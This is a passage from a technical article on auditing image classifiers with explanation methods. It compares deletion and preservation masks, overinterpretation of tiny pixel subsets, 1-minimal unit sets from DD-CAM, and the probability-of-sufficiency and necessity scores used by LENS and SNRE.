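To draw conclusions about the classifier in general, the auditor has to repeat the tests on many photographs, including watermarked pictures of other things. Fong and Vedaldi, for example, compared deletion masks at the eyes and feet of animals in 3,558 images from 76 classes. In every class, the masks on average removed more at the eyes than at the feet. The average mask value, which is lower where more is removed, was 3.82 times as high at the feet as at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times as high for bison.

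### The spoon in the same terms

Fong and Vedaldi tested the effect of removing the spoon by perturbing it by hand with a box. This was a useful check because a plain box can't contain the fine patterns that an optimizer might use to fool the classifier. But they didn't test whether the spoon alone produces "chocolate sauce". It might be enough by itself, or only together with the sauce on the plate.

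Their explanation is that spoons are more common than jars in the training images, a correlation the classifier could have learned. To test whether it did, a researcher could blur the spoons in many "chocolate sauce" photographs and add spoons to plates without sauce. The researchers who found the printed characters on chest X-rays went further and retrained the classifier without the characters.

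### Pixels that look meaningless but are sufficient

A sufficient region doesn't have to show anything a person would recognize. Carter and colleagues searched for minimal sets of pixels that keep a prediction confident when the average colour replaces everything else. On the small images of CIFAR-10, networks kept 99% confidence with fewer than 5% of the pixels on average. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. In an image of a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the plate and the table behind it.

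Four people tried to classify CIFAR-10 images with only 5% of the pixels visible. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see whole images.

Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where nothing meaningful is visible. They regard it as a fault that the networks learn from real patterns in the benchmark. To support this, they trained new networks on the 5% subsets alone:

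| Network | Original network, full images | Original network, 5% subsets | New network, 5% subsets | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The second column of percentages is almost guaranteed to be close to the first, because the search chose the pixels in each image to preserve the network's own prediction. The third column is better evidence, because those networks were never trained on full images.

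But a new network could learn to infer the class from the positions of the kept pixels, because the original network's predictions, which were usually right, determined which pixels to keep in every test image. It couldn't do this with random subsets. Training a network on the positions alone, with all the kept pixels set to one colour, would show how much the positions reveal about the class.

The other explanation is that images that are 95% grey are too unnatural to show how the classifier works on photographs. Fong and Vedaldi made a similar argument about artifacts, which belong to a set of images that a network almost never receives in normal use. Carter and colleagues reply that, unlike adversarial examples, their subsets contain only unmodified pixels. The kept pixels are unmodified, but the sharp edges between them and the grey background are not in the original photograph.

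Comparisons between networks fit this second explanation fairly well. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. If the subsets contained ordinary evidence for each class, the second network should have classified them more accurately. The result also fits Carter and colleagues' view that the benchmark contains many patterns and each network learns its own.

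They also trained and tested networks with a random 20% of the pixels set to zero. The sufficient subsets became larger, and ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. They suggest that the missing pixels disrupt misleading signals. But this training makes missing pixels familiar to the networks, so the second explanation also predicts larger subsets.

The networks are flawed under either explanation, because they were slightly more confident on the 5% subsets, where they should have been uncertain, than on the full images. The evidence doesn't establish that they rely on those particular pixels when the whole photograph is visible. The search also partly determines where the pixels are. For ResNet20 they clustered along the bottom border because of how the algorithm broke ties, and a second algorithm found different subsets.

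The pizza result therefore shows that the plate and table were enough for a confident prediction, but the network may also use the pizza. The natural next test would be to replace only the selected pixels, although the prediction could stay the same because the pizza is also enough.

### A set from which nothing can be dropped

Some methods guarantee that every part of a sufficient set is needed *within that set*. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) does this for a classifier's internal units, which are feature maps in convolutional networks and patch tokens in transformers. It finds a *1-minimal* set of units. Zeroing every unit outside the set preserves the predicted label, but zeroing any one unit in the set as well changes it.

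The search uses delta debugging, a method programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. It tries to drop large groups of units first and moves to smaller groups when that fails. In an example from Khadka and colleagues, the prediction depends on units 2 and 4 together, out of eight units. The search can't drop units 1 to 4, but it can drop units 5 to 8. It then drops unit 1 and unit 3, leaving units 2 and 4.

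Now suppose units 6 and 7 together are also enough. This time the search succeeds in dropping units 1 to 4 at the start, and it ends with 6 and 7. Dropping either unit from this pair loses the label. In the full network, however, dropping unit 6 doesn't change the label, because units 2 and 4 are still active. If the units were numbered differently, the search could have ended with 2 and 4 instead.

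The same reasoning applies to pixels, so a preservation mask with no unnecessary parts can consist entirely of parts the classifier doesn't need when it has the full image. Like the decision tree's minimal explanations, a 1-minimal set also isn't necessarily the smallest. Khadka and colleagues state this limit and define necessity as local to the set.

The guarantee of 1-minimality may not hold for networks such as ResNet-50, where feature maps contribute additively to the class scores and the search tests each unit only once. Suppose three units contribute $+2$, $+1.5$ and $-3$ to the predicted label's lead over its only rival, so the lead is 0.5. Dropping either of the first two would lose the label, so the search keeps both. It then drops the third, which raises the lead to 3.5. Either remaining unit is now enough alone, so the set isn't 1-minimal. A second pass would fix this by dropping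 one of them.

The final heatmap also supports a weaker conclusion than the set of units does. The pixels under its bright area may not be sufficient, even though the units were, because the heatmap is an enlarged, weighted average of the selected units and each unit can respond to a large part of the picture. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the heatmaps' average overlap with radiologists' boxes was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the best of seven related methods. This measures agreement with radiologists and doesn't test whether the classifier needed the marked area.

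### Separate scores for sufficiency and necessity

A yes-or-no answer hides how often a region is enough or needed. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, replace it with two probabilities. They first choose a collection of inputs to test, such as edited versions of one image. For a condition $c$, such as "part $a$ is visible", and an outcome $y$, such as the label "seal", they define:

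$$PS(c,y) = P(\text{outcome } y \mid c \text{ holds}), \qquad PN(c,y) = P(c \text{ holds} \mid \text{outcome } y).$$

Watson and colleagues compare the *probability of sufficiency* to precision and the *probability of necessity* to recall. The probability of sufficiency is low if the condition often holds without the outcome, and the probability of necessity is low if the outcome often occurs without the condition.

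Take an image with two parts, $a$ and $b$, and test all four combinations of visible and hidden parts equally often:

| The classifier needs | PS of "$a$ visible" for the class | PN of "$a$ visible" for the class | PS of "$a$ hidden" for losing the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| either part | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| both parts | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

When either part is enough, the class appears in three of the four versions, and $a$ is visible in two of those three, so the PN is 2/3.

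The last column is the closest to a deletion test, because it measures how often hiding a part makes the model stop predicting the class. In this framework it is a *sufficiency* score, because it measures whether the absence of the part is sufficient for the absence of the class. "Minimally sufficient" would have been correct for the spoon in this sense.

LENS, a method by Watson and colleagues, lists every minimal condition whose PS reaches a chosen threshold. It also reports the list's PN, the share of positive outcomes that at least one listed condition covers. Raising the threshold removes conditions from the list, which tends to lower its PN. On 100 loan applications with a threshold of 0.9, LENS always met the threshold, while Anchors, which returns a single rule, missed it for 14%.

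One of their text examples shows why both tests are useful. A classifier labels the sentence "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. It gives the same label when a filler token replaces every word except "choose", but replacing only "better" changes the label to positive. The sufficient set and the destroying set therefore don't overlap, which a mask for either goal alone would not have shown. It follows that the score isn't monotone if both tests use the same filler.

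LENS has to check every combination of features, and Watson and colleagues say it can't be applied directly to images. They recommend dividing the input into a few meaningful parts. For the watermark audit, the parts could be the watermark, the horse's head, its body and the background. Four parts give only 16 edited images, which are enough to detect the classifier that needs any two of the watermark, head and body.

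### Trading sufficiency against necessity

An uneven weight $\alpha$ in the weighted sum from *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* weakens the guarantee for one of the two goals. If the sum for a region equals $\epsilon$, the model's score on the region alone is within $\epsilon/\alpha$ of its original score, and its score with the region removed is within $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$ of its score on the fully replaced input. At $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, these limits are about 0.06 and 0.5. A region can therefore have a small weighted sum and still barely meet the deletion goal.

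The content used to fill replaced areas also affects which regions count as necessary. Bharti and colleagues trained a classifier to detect smiles and filled the replaced areas with a generative model. The sufficient masks covered only the smile. When the generator replaced only the smile, it usually drew another one, so the prediction didn't change. The necessary masks therefore also had to include the dimples and eyes.

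This means that the rest of the face is enough for the generator to guess that the person was smiling, not that the classifier ignores the mouth. Covering the mouth with a grey patch might well change the prediction.

Two masks can also differ because of the replacement, even when the model combines its inputs simply. In an experiment with linear regression, the model only added up ten weighted features, but the best set of features still changed with $\alpha$. In the earlier additive cases, both goals had the same best set. Here the features are correlated, and the replacement predicts the hidden ones from the visible ones, so the effect of showing a feature depends on which others are visible.

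### Regions of inputs instead of regions of an image

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, ask a broader question with a method called SNRE. Their "regions" aren't patches of a picture. $A$ is a set of possible inputs, and $B$ is a set of possible outputs. SNRE looks for a pair in which inputs inside $A$ give outputs in $B$ and inputs outside $A$ don't. It estimates the strength of this relation as a product:

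$$\widehat{\text{PNS}}(A,B) = (\text{share of inputs in } A \text{ with output in } B) \times (\text{share of inputs outside } A \text{ with output outside } B).$$

The first factor measures sufficiency, and the second measures necessity. The second is like a deletion test. It differs from the PN of Watson and colleagues, which starts from the positive outcomes.

On four tabular data sets, SNRE's products ranged from 0.750 to 0.988, the highest of 18 methods each time. It had an advantage because it optimizes this product directly, and Chen and colleagues had to convert the output of some competitors into regions. The results for credit risk, which include two rule-learning methods, show what the product leaves out:

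| Method | Necessity | Sufficiency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 0.590 | 0.985 | 0.582 |
| IMLI | 0.869 | 0.606 | 0.527 |
| SNRE | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.750 |

DRNet and IMLI have similar products, but DRNet's condition misses many of the cases, while IMLI's condition often holds without the outcome. A reader can see this difference only in the separate scores.

A reader can use SNRE to draw conclusions about a model's behavior over a whole population of inputs, which a mask for one photograph doesn't allow. But Chen and colleagues tested it only on tabular and synthetic data. SNRE describes $A$ with a quadratic formula that has a coefficient for every pair of features, so the pixel values of a 224 by 224 color image would require more than ten billion coefficients. Like LENS, it would need a short list of meaningful features instead of pixel values.

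### Two masks or one

A combined mask has the same problem as the product, because it looks the same whether either of two parts is enough or both are needed. In the audit, if either the watermark or the horse is enough for the classifier, it will probably label a watermarked car "horse". If it needs both, it will probably miss horses in photographs without the watermark. These two errors require different tests and different new training data.

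*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* reports that patterns of sufficiency and necessity differ between models, so these patterns are also useful for comparing models. A combined mask is more convenient if a reader only wants to find the pixels to inspect.

Two masks are most informative when each is reported with two scores, one with only the marked region visible and one with only that region replaced. Computing the extra scores takes at most a few more runs of the classifier, while the optimization takes hundreds. An auditor who has only a combined mask can score the watermark and the horse separately, as with the skis and their surroundings.
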